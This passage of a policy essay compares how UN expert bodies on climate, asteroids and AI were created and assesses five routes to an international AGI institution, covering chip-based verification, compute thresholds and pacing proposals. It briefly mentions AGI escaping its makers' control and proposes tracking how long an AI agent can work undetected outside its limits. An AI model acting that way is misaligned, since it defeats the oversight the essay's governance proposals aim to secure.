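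Haas also argues that cooperation built with experts' help may last even after the powerful states behind it can no longer hold it together. This prediction is now being tested. If the IPCC still produces its next reports without the United States, that will be better evidence for Haas than anything from the 1980s.

### Governments using experts

Haas also describes the rival view, in which leaders listen only to advice that serves aims they already have. Experts are useful to these leaders because they can justify a policy of waiting and take the blame later. If this view is right, we would expect governments to keep the parts of a proposal they can control and drop the parts that would bind them, and the most powerful government affected to get the design it wants.

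Almost every case in the table fits the prediction about what governments keep. The early IPCC shows how control worked. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* counts 90 government representatives at the panel's first session, of whom 55 came from eight countries, including 15 from the United States and 11 from Japan. The working groups already had their mandates and work plans by the time the panel set up a committee to bring in more developing countries.

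The prediction about the most powerful government fails at least twice. Washington got the kind of climate panel it had asked for but not the delay it wanted, because governments signed a treaty within four years. The scientist who ran the Environmental Defense Fund's atmosphere programme in the 1980s later wrote that the panel existed partly thanks to "a miscalculation by the Reagan Administration". The prediction also fails for the Scientific Panel on AI, because the United States voted against its members and lost.

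Voting rules explain part of the difference, since one reluctant government can block a proposal in COPUOS but not in the Assembly. Anyone who explains a result by interests therefore has to specify whose interests counted under the deciding body's rules. Global health scholars have a similar disagreement. *Agency, Structure and the Power of Global Health Networks* answers two critics, Marten and Smith, who argue that expert networks are effective only where states back them. It accepts that states remain central but finds problems with the rest of their argument.

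Explanations from interests are also too easy to construct after the fact, because whatever a government did can be called its interest. The climate case avoids this problem because American agencies put their positions on record before the panel existed, but in the asteroid case the space powers' motives are a guess. Interests also explain little about why a subject comes up when it does.

### Windows for ready proposals

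The fourth explanation is strongest on timing. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set it out in 1984 in a book about how subjects reach the US government's agenda. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the framework that grew out of it. In this framework, problems compete for attention, people inside and outside government work up solutions, and politics changes, all more or less separately. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and a person who has put time and money into a proposal can connect all three before it closes.

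If this explanation is right, governments take up finished proposals after a shock, and shocks without a finished proposal produce only attention. The AI Advisory Body fits best, since Guterres's proposal had been pending for three years when it went ahead, within a year of ChatGPT's release. The AI incidents of 2026 also fit, since no draft treaty was ready and they produced only attention.

Other cases go against it:

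- **Asteroids.** The plan for a disaster planning group was finished when the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded, and governments rejected the group anyway.
- **Climate.** An account summarised in a bibliography by Allan credits the heat wave and drought of 1988 with having "catalyzed the will for action". That may be true of the treaty, but the WMO had asked for an intergovernmental assessment the year before.
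- **Future generations.** Kingdon allowed for windows that open on schedule. Campaigners had proposals ready for three UN summits, and still have no commissioner.
- **AGI.** The request for a special session was ready a year before the incidents of 2026, but it was not among the requests reported from the Security Council meeting that followed them.

Kingdon's theory doesn't predict anything if its defenders can always say that politics wasn't ready. They can say so in all of these cases, and they may be right. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) ask whether researchers can move beyond "a flexible metaphor" and identify what each part of the framework causes. Few people try. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework's main texts, but only 334 whose abstracts described applying it.

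There is better evidence that agendas move in jumps. Lundgren et al. (2016) analysed nearly 20,000 decisions by five international organizations and found long stable periods broken by sudden large changes in all five. The jumps were more frequent where the voting rules, the number of members and their disagreements made decisions harder. This pattern is consistent with windows opened by outside events, but it is equally consistent with pressure building up behind a slow procedure until it forces a change, without any outside event.

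### The failures nobody recorded

The evidence for all four explanations is skewed toward successes, because most failures leave no records. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on Haas's idea is limited to single case studies of groups of scientists.

A made-up example shows how much this can mislead. Suppose 100 groups bring proposals to the UN, and 70 of them find a government sponsor. Five proposals become standing bodies, all of them sponsored. A researcher who studies only those five concludes that sponsors are the key to success. But 65 of the 70 sponsored proposals failed, a success rate of about 7%, and the researcher can't see this because nobody documented the other 95 cases.

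The number of proposals is unknown. Carayannis and Weiss cite a yearbook that counted 71,397 international organizations in 2018, and no one has a list of everything they proposed. Even accounts of famous cases can omit the early history. Accounts of the IPCC tend to begin at Villach in 1985, but Agrawala notes that the WMO had already set up expert panels on climate change in 1974 and 1975, the second at the Assembly's request. Omitting those panels makes the scientists at Villach seem to have acted faster than they did.

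Groups also exaggerate, as the Millennium Project did about its 55 "interviews" and the B612 Foundation did about asteroid deflection. But the record will also leave out outsiders who are good at knowing when to let governments and UN staff take the credit, as Carayannis and Weiss advise.

Haas and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing countries where an expert group was active with countries where it wasn't. That method works for national policy, but not for UN proposals, because each proposal has only one outcome and there is no second case to compare it with.

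### Which proposals became bodies

Subject to those cautions, the table compares the proposed bodies against some conditions that might matter. It leaves out the Futures Lab because Guterres created it without asking governments.

| Proposed body | Power to decide for governments | Backer inside the UN | Earlier UN expert group | Needed new UN money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | No | Yes | Yes | No | Created |
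| Asteroid warning network | No | Yes | Yes | No | Created |
| Asteroid mission planning group | No | Yes | Yes | No | Created |
| Scientific Panel on AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Created |
| Global Dialogue on AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Created |
| Asteroid disaster planning group | No | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Envoy for future generations | No | Yes | No | Yes | On hold |
| AGI observatory | No | No | No | Not settled | Not taken up |
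| Asteroid oversight group | Yes | Until 2012 | Yes | Probably | Dropped |
| AGI agency | Yes | No | No | Not settled | Not taken up |

All five bodies that governments created had someone inside the UN pushing for them. All five relied on donations, on members paying their own way or on existing staff. In each case, a weaker UN-appointed expert group had come first: the six climate advisers of 1986, Action Team 14, and the Advisory Body on AI. Those groups mattered less for what they wrote than for making the next body easier to agree to, because governments were replacing or extending an existing group instead of creating something new.

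Several things that campaigners value do not recur across the cases. Fame didn't help the Club of Rome. A sudden event preceded the creation of the AI bodies, but none preceded the plans for the other bodies. Exact science helped with asteroids, but AI has no comparable science. American support was decisive for the IPCC but missing when the Assembly appointed the AI panel's members.

The asteroid disaster planning group met all of these conditions, and governments still said no. The conditions may be necessary, but they are not sufficient. They were also chosen after the results were known, which made it easier to find ones that fit.

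The cases only weakly support the common belief that governments accept bodies that inform and refuse bodies that command. Governments created five of the eight bodies without power to decide and neither of the two with it. But if they had chosen five of the ten at random, there would still be about a 22% chance (5/10 × 4/9) that they left out both bodies with that power. The evidence is weaker still because the ten are not independent, since four came from one asteroid plan and two from one negotiation on AI.

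Comparing parts of a single proposal gives better evidence than the count. The asteroid bodies had the same authors, went to the same committee and came up for decision over the same few years, so few other differences could explain why governments treated them differently. Governments kept the groups that report and advise and removed the one that would have decided when to act. Climate negotiators made a similar choice when they accepted regular assessments and rejected the Toronto target.

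These cases don't show whether governments were refusing the authority or the cost, though, because none of the ten would have had real authority at no cost. The asteroid oversight group would have needed staff and a budget as well as power. The envoy for future generations would have had no power to command anyone, and governments still declined to fund the post.

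## From past cases to an AGI institution: the argument and the routes

People who want an international institution for AGI often point to cases like these. Their argument has four premises:

1. Expert groups have helped to create international bodies that deal with distant risks.
2. Campaigners for an AGI institution can meet the conditions that helped those groups.
3. AGI resembles the earlier problems in the ways that matter.
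4. Governments have enough time to create the institution before AGI arrives.

If all four premises are true, expert groups have a reasonable chance of getting an AGI institution that is ready when governments need it. "Institution" here covers both a panel that writes reports and an agency that can stop a company from training a model. The premises are much easier to defend for a panel, but many people who worry about losing control of AGI want something closer to an agency.

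### What experts have obtained

Experts have clearly helped to create bodies that collect evidence and advise, but none of the cases so far produced a body with power over the people who cause the risk. Nuclear energy is the best place to look for one, because scientists asked for international control from the start.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some discuss the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried, with limited success at best, to persuade his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. After the war, influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the UN in 1946, an international body would have controlled uranium and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself.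 The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way of locking in American dominance.

Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953, when the Soviet Union already had its own bombs. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects their facilities to check that they aren't diverting material to weapons. These inspections are more intrusive than anything governments accepted on climate or asteroids, though the agency's powers are much weaker than those in the Baruch Plan. Nuclear history shows that governments can agree to inspections. But it gives little reason to think that an expert group could persuade them to, because the IAEA's sponsor was the president of a superpower.

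### Meeting the conditions

The bodies that governments created in the earlier cases had a backer inside the UN, built on an earlier expert group, needed no new UN money and could not make decisions for governments. An AGI working group inside the Scientific Panel would meet all these conditions. An agency with inspectors would not meet the last two, because it would need money and power to be useful. The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year, while the IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million.

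A large enough shock might loosen the conditions. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that proposals that would normally have looked naive got a serious hearing between 1944 and 1951. But the Baruch Plan failed even then, and the AI incidents of 2026 were a far smaller shock than Hiroshima. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) takes the attack on Hugging Face very seriously but acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

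### Companies and rivals

Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and fund most asteroid searches. A company can hide problems from its own government, as the Australian breach showed on a small scale. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the number of companies that matter at only 5 to 10, and noted that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three firms. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In this respect AGI may be easier to govern than nuclear energy, as long as the best models keep needing enormous numbers of chips.

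Rivalry is a more serious difference. Every government wants warning of an asteroid because nobody gains from an impact, but a government that gets AGI first might gain a lasting military and economic advantage, or believe that it will. Stafford and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, modelled such races and found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. They also found that safety research can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

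Defenders of the argument from precedent can answer that the United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals but still agreed on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which limits which states may have them. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, attribute that agreement to mutual vulnerability. Each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained if no other state acquired nuclear weapons. The researchers think a similar deal on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

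Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A president who expects to win the race and keep control of the result has little reason to accept limits. One who thinks AGI might escape its makers' control in any country has nearly as good a reason to accept them as the superpowers had in 1968. Experts can influence that belief, and this is probably the most useful thing they can do for an agreement.

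### An "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA is one of the most frequent models for an AGI institution because it sets safety standards, spreads useful technology and inspects. Hatz found that most analyses of the idea stress its limits:

- The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.
- AI changes much faster than international institutions do.
- Companies and other private groups play a larger part in AI than they did in early nuclear work.
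- Governments don't agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima.
- Software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

The last of these is the deepest problem. If a plant declares 100 kg of enriched uranium and inspectors find 92 kg, somebody has to explain where the other 8 kg went. But if someone copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, onto a computer in another country, an inspector who checks the original finds nothing missing.

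Researchers have therefore looked for something inspectors can count, and most have settled on chips. The UN's scientific advisers explain why in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Developers of the most advanced AI need huge amounts of computing power. That power is housed in large data centres that are hard to hide, governments can deny access to it, and inspectors can measure it. The advisers add that any scheme based on the key hardware is contentious because some countries already restrict its export.

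Belfield describes one way to check for secret training. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

Belfield's larger plan copies the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept inspection and get access to the technology. Each government would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would certify the regulators. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The plan might appeal to the many governments at the UN that care most about building their own AI capacity, because chips are part of what they lack. But the United States would have to let an international agency influence who gets American technology. A club of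 advanced countries could also widen the gap with the rest, as critics have said of the nuclear rules.

Belfield thought that building these institutions might take "years or decades", but that the first steps had already happened. One was an American executive order that made companies report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power. If someone finds a way to train with much less computing power, or publishes the weights of a dangerous model, controls on chips will come too late.

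Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds. It gives researchers concepts for thinking about deterrence and stability, offers cautionary examples of failed plans, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These are fair points, but they don't support the argument from precedent, which depends on AGI being similar to the earlier problems. Hatz's review also included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so it probably misses people who find the comparison useless. If even the people it includes mostly warn against copying the IAEA, their warning deserves extra weight.

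### Thresholds in place of a definition

A treaty doesn't have to mention AGI to set a threshold that inspectors can check, so the dispute over what AGI means matters less. The revoked American order set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and the EU's AI Act also ties extra duties to computing power.

A fixed threshold goes out of date, though. Suppose that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year as methods improve, and that a treaty takes five years to come into force. A system that needed 10^26 operations when governments chose the threshold would need only 1/32 as many, about 3 × 10^24, when the treaty took effect, so developers could build it without reaching the threshold. Negotiators would have to let a technical body lower the threshold without reopening the treaty, and governments have been reluctant to hand over such decisions.

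The main proposals of 2026 use a different marker, AI that does AI research. An evaluator inside a company could see whether its newest model is helping to build the next one. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so negotiators would still have to decide how much automated work is too much.

### Whether there is time

The table takes the time each result needed and applies it to a proposal that somebody makes in January 2027.

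| Case | Time it took | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel on AI, from governments' promise to the members' appointment | 17 months | Mid-2028 |
| IPCC, from the Villach meeting to the first session | 3 years | Early 2030 |
| Asteroid bodies, from the astronauts' report to the Assembly's resolution | 5 years | Spring 2032 |
| Climate convention, from the Villach meeting to signing | Almost 7 years | Late 2033 |
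| IAEA, from the Baruch Plan to the agency | 11 years | Early 2038 |

These times come only from successful cases, so they are somewhat optimistic. Campaigners for a guardian of future generations are still waiting after more than 30 years.

Forecasts of AGI differ widely. Amodei (2026) wrote in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that another year or two of progress at the same rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That would be between mid-2027 and mid-2028, by which time governments could at most have appointed another panel. In May 2026, Jerome Glenn estimated that AI that rewrites its own code was two to five years away. Governments could set up a body like the IPCC only in the later part of that range, and could not conclude a treaty within it. An agency that took as long to set up as the IAEA would be ready in time only if AGI arrives in the late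 2030s or after.

According to the UN's scientific advisers, the computing power used to train the most advanced AI has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in three years, the time governments needed to set up the IPCC.

Forecasts like Amodei's deserve some doubt. The head of an AI company has commercial reasons to say that his product will soon be extraordinary, and experts in the earlier cases sometimes expected things too soon, as Schweickart did with his count of near-Earth objects. But AI has often progressed faster than expected. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, wrote when signing the employees' letter of July 2026 that the speed of progress had been a surprise "again and again".

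Governments can prepare for AGI without knowing when it will arrive. A May 2026 paper listed on the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* page recommends steps that make sense whenever AGI comes. But the steps that need the most international agreement also take the longest, so a short timeline rules them out first.

Crises can speed up diplomacy. The essay *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that Washington will deal with superintelligence through an emergency meeting and quick presidential decisions based on whatever plans and tools exist, without anyone first spending years building an expert bureaucracy. Similarly, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took only eight months to agree on a hotline. But the hotline was a narrow arrangement between two governments that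 both wanted it, and that kind of speed would help far less in creating an inspectorate.

### Proposals to buy time

Some of the main proposals of 2026 would slow AI down to give governments and researchers more time to prepare. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. Many headlines overstated the request, which did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The paper argued that competition stops any single company or country from slowing down alone, and that companies and countries lack the means to slow down together.

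The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had more than 1,300. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Some of them were therefore asking the government to help restrain companies they lead.

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as its staff, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and speed limits, and the United States would then seek whatever agreement with authoritarian governments it could verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls on Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve its successors, and some control over the pace of the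 most advanced models. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), a mathematician who wants development to stop, compares this in the post *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving towards a cliff in fog.

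The arithmetic partly supports him. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models follow once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. These totals overstate the delay, because companies could keep using their older models for research during each wait.

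Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights is about three months behind the best American models on sale. American companies' unreleased models may be further ahead, but a lead of months would still be too short. Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

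If Lifland is right, the pacing proposals can't repair the argument based on past cases. A slowdown would give governments time to reach an agreement with China, but a long slowdown requires that agreement first. Amodei's plan makes sense only if gaining a year or so at home is worthwhile in itself. It may well be, since companies could use the time to study failures in their existing models.

### Five routes

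In September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation saw governments working on AI in three ways: through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's open processes. The UN work consists of expert advice and a possible treaty, and national law is another route.

| Route | Possible sponsors | Nearest precedent | Main obstacle | Early sign of success |
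|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the Scientific Panel | Its co-chairs; governments at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact | IPCC special reports | Members' other priorities | A regular brief on AI that does AI research |
| General Assembly convention and agency | A government willing to propose it; perhaps China | Climate convention; 2017 nuclear ban treaty | American opposition | A resolution that opens negotiations |
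| US–China agreement that others join | The two presidents | Nuclear hotline; NPT | Mistrust and export controls | A joint text on verification |
| Coalition of willing states | Finland, Norway and their partners; national AI institutes | 1997 land mine treaty | Countries that build the best models stay out | A shared licensing rule |
| National law and company commitments | White House, Congress, European Commission | Basel banking rules | Companies supervising themselves | Critical audits that the public can read |

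### Extending the Scientific Panel

Members of the existing Panel could set up a working group on the most advanced systems without asking governments for a new body or treaty. Governments could also widen the Panel's mandate when they review the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

The most valuable thing the Panel could add is a measure that governments accept in advance. Asteroid experts had their warning threshold before they needed it. The Panel could publish a small, fixed set of indicators every few months, such as how much of AI research is automated and how long an AI agent can work undetected outside its limits. Ministers who had watched a number rise for two years would find it harder to call the danger hypothetical. In July 2026 the World Economic Forum's AGI council suggested that cybersecurity may show advances in AI earlier than ordinary benchmarks do, so the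 Panel could start with indicators from that field.

The Panel's members would have to want this, and in May many of them ranked other problems higher. They also depend on companies for data. Companies could share their internal measurements voluntarily, as some already do with evaluators, but the Panel cannot require them to. This is the easiest route. It would restrain nobody by itself, but the other four would all work better with an agreed account of the evidence.

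### A General Assembly convention and agency

A treaty open to all governments would have the most legitimacy, and its sponsors could start the negotiations with a majority vote that no country can veto. The Millennium Project and the UNCPGA panel favour this route. So does an expert group from the World Internet Conference, an organization based in China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), the group's report, proposes a framework with the UN at its centre. The group's two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, but nearly all the writers were from Chinese institutions, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba and Tencent. The report is some evidence that a UN treaty would suit China, though the Chinese government hasn't proposed one.

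The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a less encouraging model than the climate convention, which campaigners usually cite. Governments without nuclear weapons were tired of waiting for nuclear-armed states to disarm, so they used their majority in the UN General Assembly to open negotiations, and 122 of them adopted the treaty in July 2017. It took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

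The Assembly could produce an AGI treaty in the same way, and it would probably have the same gap. Its sponsors would have to accept that the first version would bind mostly countries that don't build advanced AI. It would not give inspectors access to data centres in the United States. Supporters of the nuclear ban argue that it makes the weapons less respectable, and an AGI treaty might similarly make AGI less respectable to investors and engineers. If the United States later changed its mind, it could join a treaty that others had already negotiated, which is the best reason to begin early.

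### A US–China agreement that others join

The two countries that build nearly all the leading models could limit most of the danger without waiting for anyone else. They could build on a small existing arrangement, the channel for AI incidents they agreed on in September 2026.

The best precedent is the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union first worked out their differences and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. Other countries then negotiated changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament, and most of the world eventually joined. Such an agreement starts with the governments whose consent matters most and gives the others something in return for accepting it.

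Proposals for this route vary widely in ambition. A report by IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid advances and to prepare ways of verifying them. That would add little to what the two sides have already agreed to discuss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is far more ambitious. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research and track AI chips to catch cheating. People could keep using today's AI. Lifland names the draft as one of two models for a deal.

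How far the two governments can go along this range depends on verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that verification tools made nuclear agreements possible between governments that didn't trust each other, and that AI needs its own. According to Hatz's review, Baker thinks verification could become as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if engineers develop the methods in advance. Nobody has tried these methods between rival powers, so for now this is a reason to fund the research.

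Most of the American proposals understate the problem of export controls. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" on chips. China could see this as an invitation to slow down while the United States keeps its lead in hardware. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. An American negotiator might have to offer chips, or a timetable for easing the controls, in return for inspections. But Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, and many members of Congress would agree.

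### A coalition of willing states

Governments that want rules can write them for themselves and invite others to join. Finland, Norway and their 20 partners took a first step toward this with their joint declaration in September. IFP recommends that national AI institutes develop shared guidelines on automated AI research and learn how to verify compliance. The institutes could do both without a treaty.

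This route has a good precedent in the 1997 land mine treaty. Canada and a group of smaller countries left a UN negotiating forum that worked by consensus and finished a treaty within about a year. Most countries eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never did, but the treaty still reduced the use of mines, partly because many of the countries that joined had mines or had been using them. By contrast, few members of a similar coalition on AGI would be able to build AGI.

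It might have more leverage than the land mine campaigners did, though, because advanced chips depend on a few firms in a few places, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If those governments supplied chips only to developers who accepted licences, even American companies would be affected. But they probably would not use that power against Washington, since several of them rely on it for their defence. The European Union could more plausibly set conditions for access to its market.

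The Global Call for AI Red Lines belongs mainly on this route. Maria Ressa, now the Scientific Panel's co-chair, announced it at the UN in September 2025 with the backing of more than 200 prominent people. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits that AI must never cross. With less than four weeks left, governments are not close. The 22-country declaration contains a principle that could become a red line, but it doesn't define a breach or set a penalty. The deadline probably helped the Call get attention, but it was never realistic. Governments took longer than the 15 months it allowed just to set up the Scientific Panel, which has no power.

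### National law and company commitments

International rules can also grow out of national ones. In 1974, after a German bank failed and left losses abroad, central bankers from rich countries set up a committee in Basel to compare how they supervised banks. In 1988 they agreed on the minimum capital banks should hold. The agreement had no legal force, but more than 100 countries wrote it into their own rules. Amodei also uses banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work inside large banks.

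The strongest argument for this route is that it acts directly on the companies and has already begun. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies have until 31 December to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for their controls are due a month later.

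*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies choose their auditors and face no penalty, at least for now. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. If the auditors' findings remain private, outsiders won't be able to tell a thorough audit from a lenient one.

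Amodei's plan would put such duties into law, but Congress may not want it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026) wants regulation but criticises the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slower one and objecting to letting the industry set its own pace.

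Both criticisms are fair about motives, but a waiting period would apply to Anthropic too, and an independent regulator could enforce it without trusting the person who suggested it. The better question is whether other countries would copy an American law. The EU has gone further on its own. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Companies selling in both places would have reason to press for matching rules.

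The Basel Committee took 14 years to produce its first capital standard, even though its members already had power over their own banks and met regularly. AI regulators are only starting to get such powers. Convergence of national rules would also leave out China unless its rules developed in the same direction. National law is still the route most likely to change what a developer does in 2027, because it doesn't require a treaty.

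### A new Secretary-General, or none

António Guterres leaves office as UN secretary-general on 31 December, and the UN has not chosen his successor. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the informal vote on 30 November with 11 votes in favour, but that two permanent members, either of which could veto her, voted against her.

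Her nearest rival, Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes in favour and one permanent member against. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and knows more than any other candidate about international inspections, had seven in favour and eight against, including three permanent members. These figures come from ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report. Some diplomats think a UN under-secretary-general may have to act as caretaker in January.

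*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next Secretary-General critical for AI, a reasonable claim for the two UN routes. Guterres appointed the advisers whose report led to the Panel, and a successor could likewise appoint an expert group on AGI institutions within weeks, without a vote. The group could make recommendations, which the Panel is barred from doing. A caretaker Secretary-General would have little standing to appoint such a group.

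The next Secretary-General will also have other priorities, and Lederer (2026), in *What will the next leader of the UN need*, expects the top one to be rebuilding the organization. The new Secretary-General will need American payments and will have just needed Washington not to veto the appointment, so they will probably be careful about proposing an AGI agency that Washington opposes.

The other three routes depend little on the appointment, because governments and companies are pursuing them outside the UN. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls on the day Guterres leaves office.
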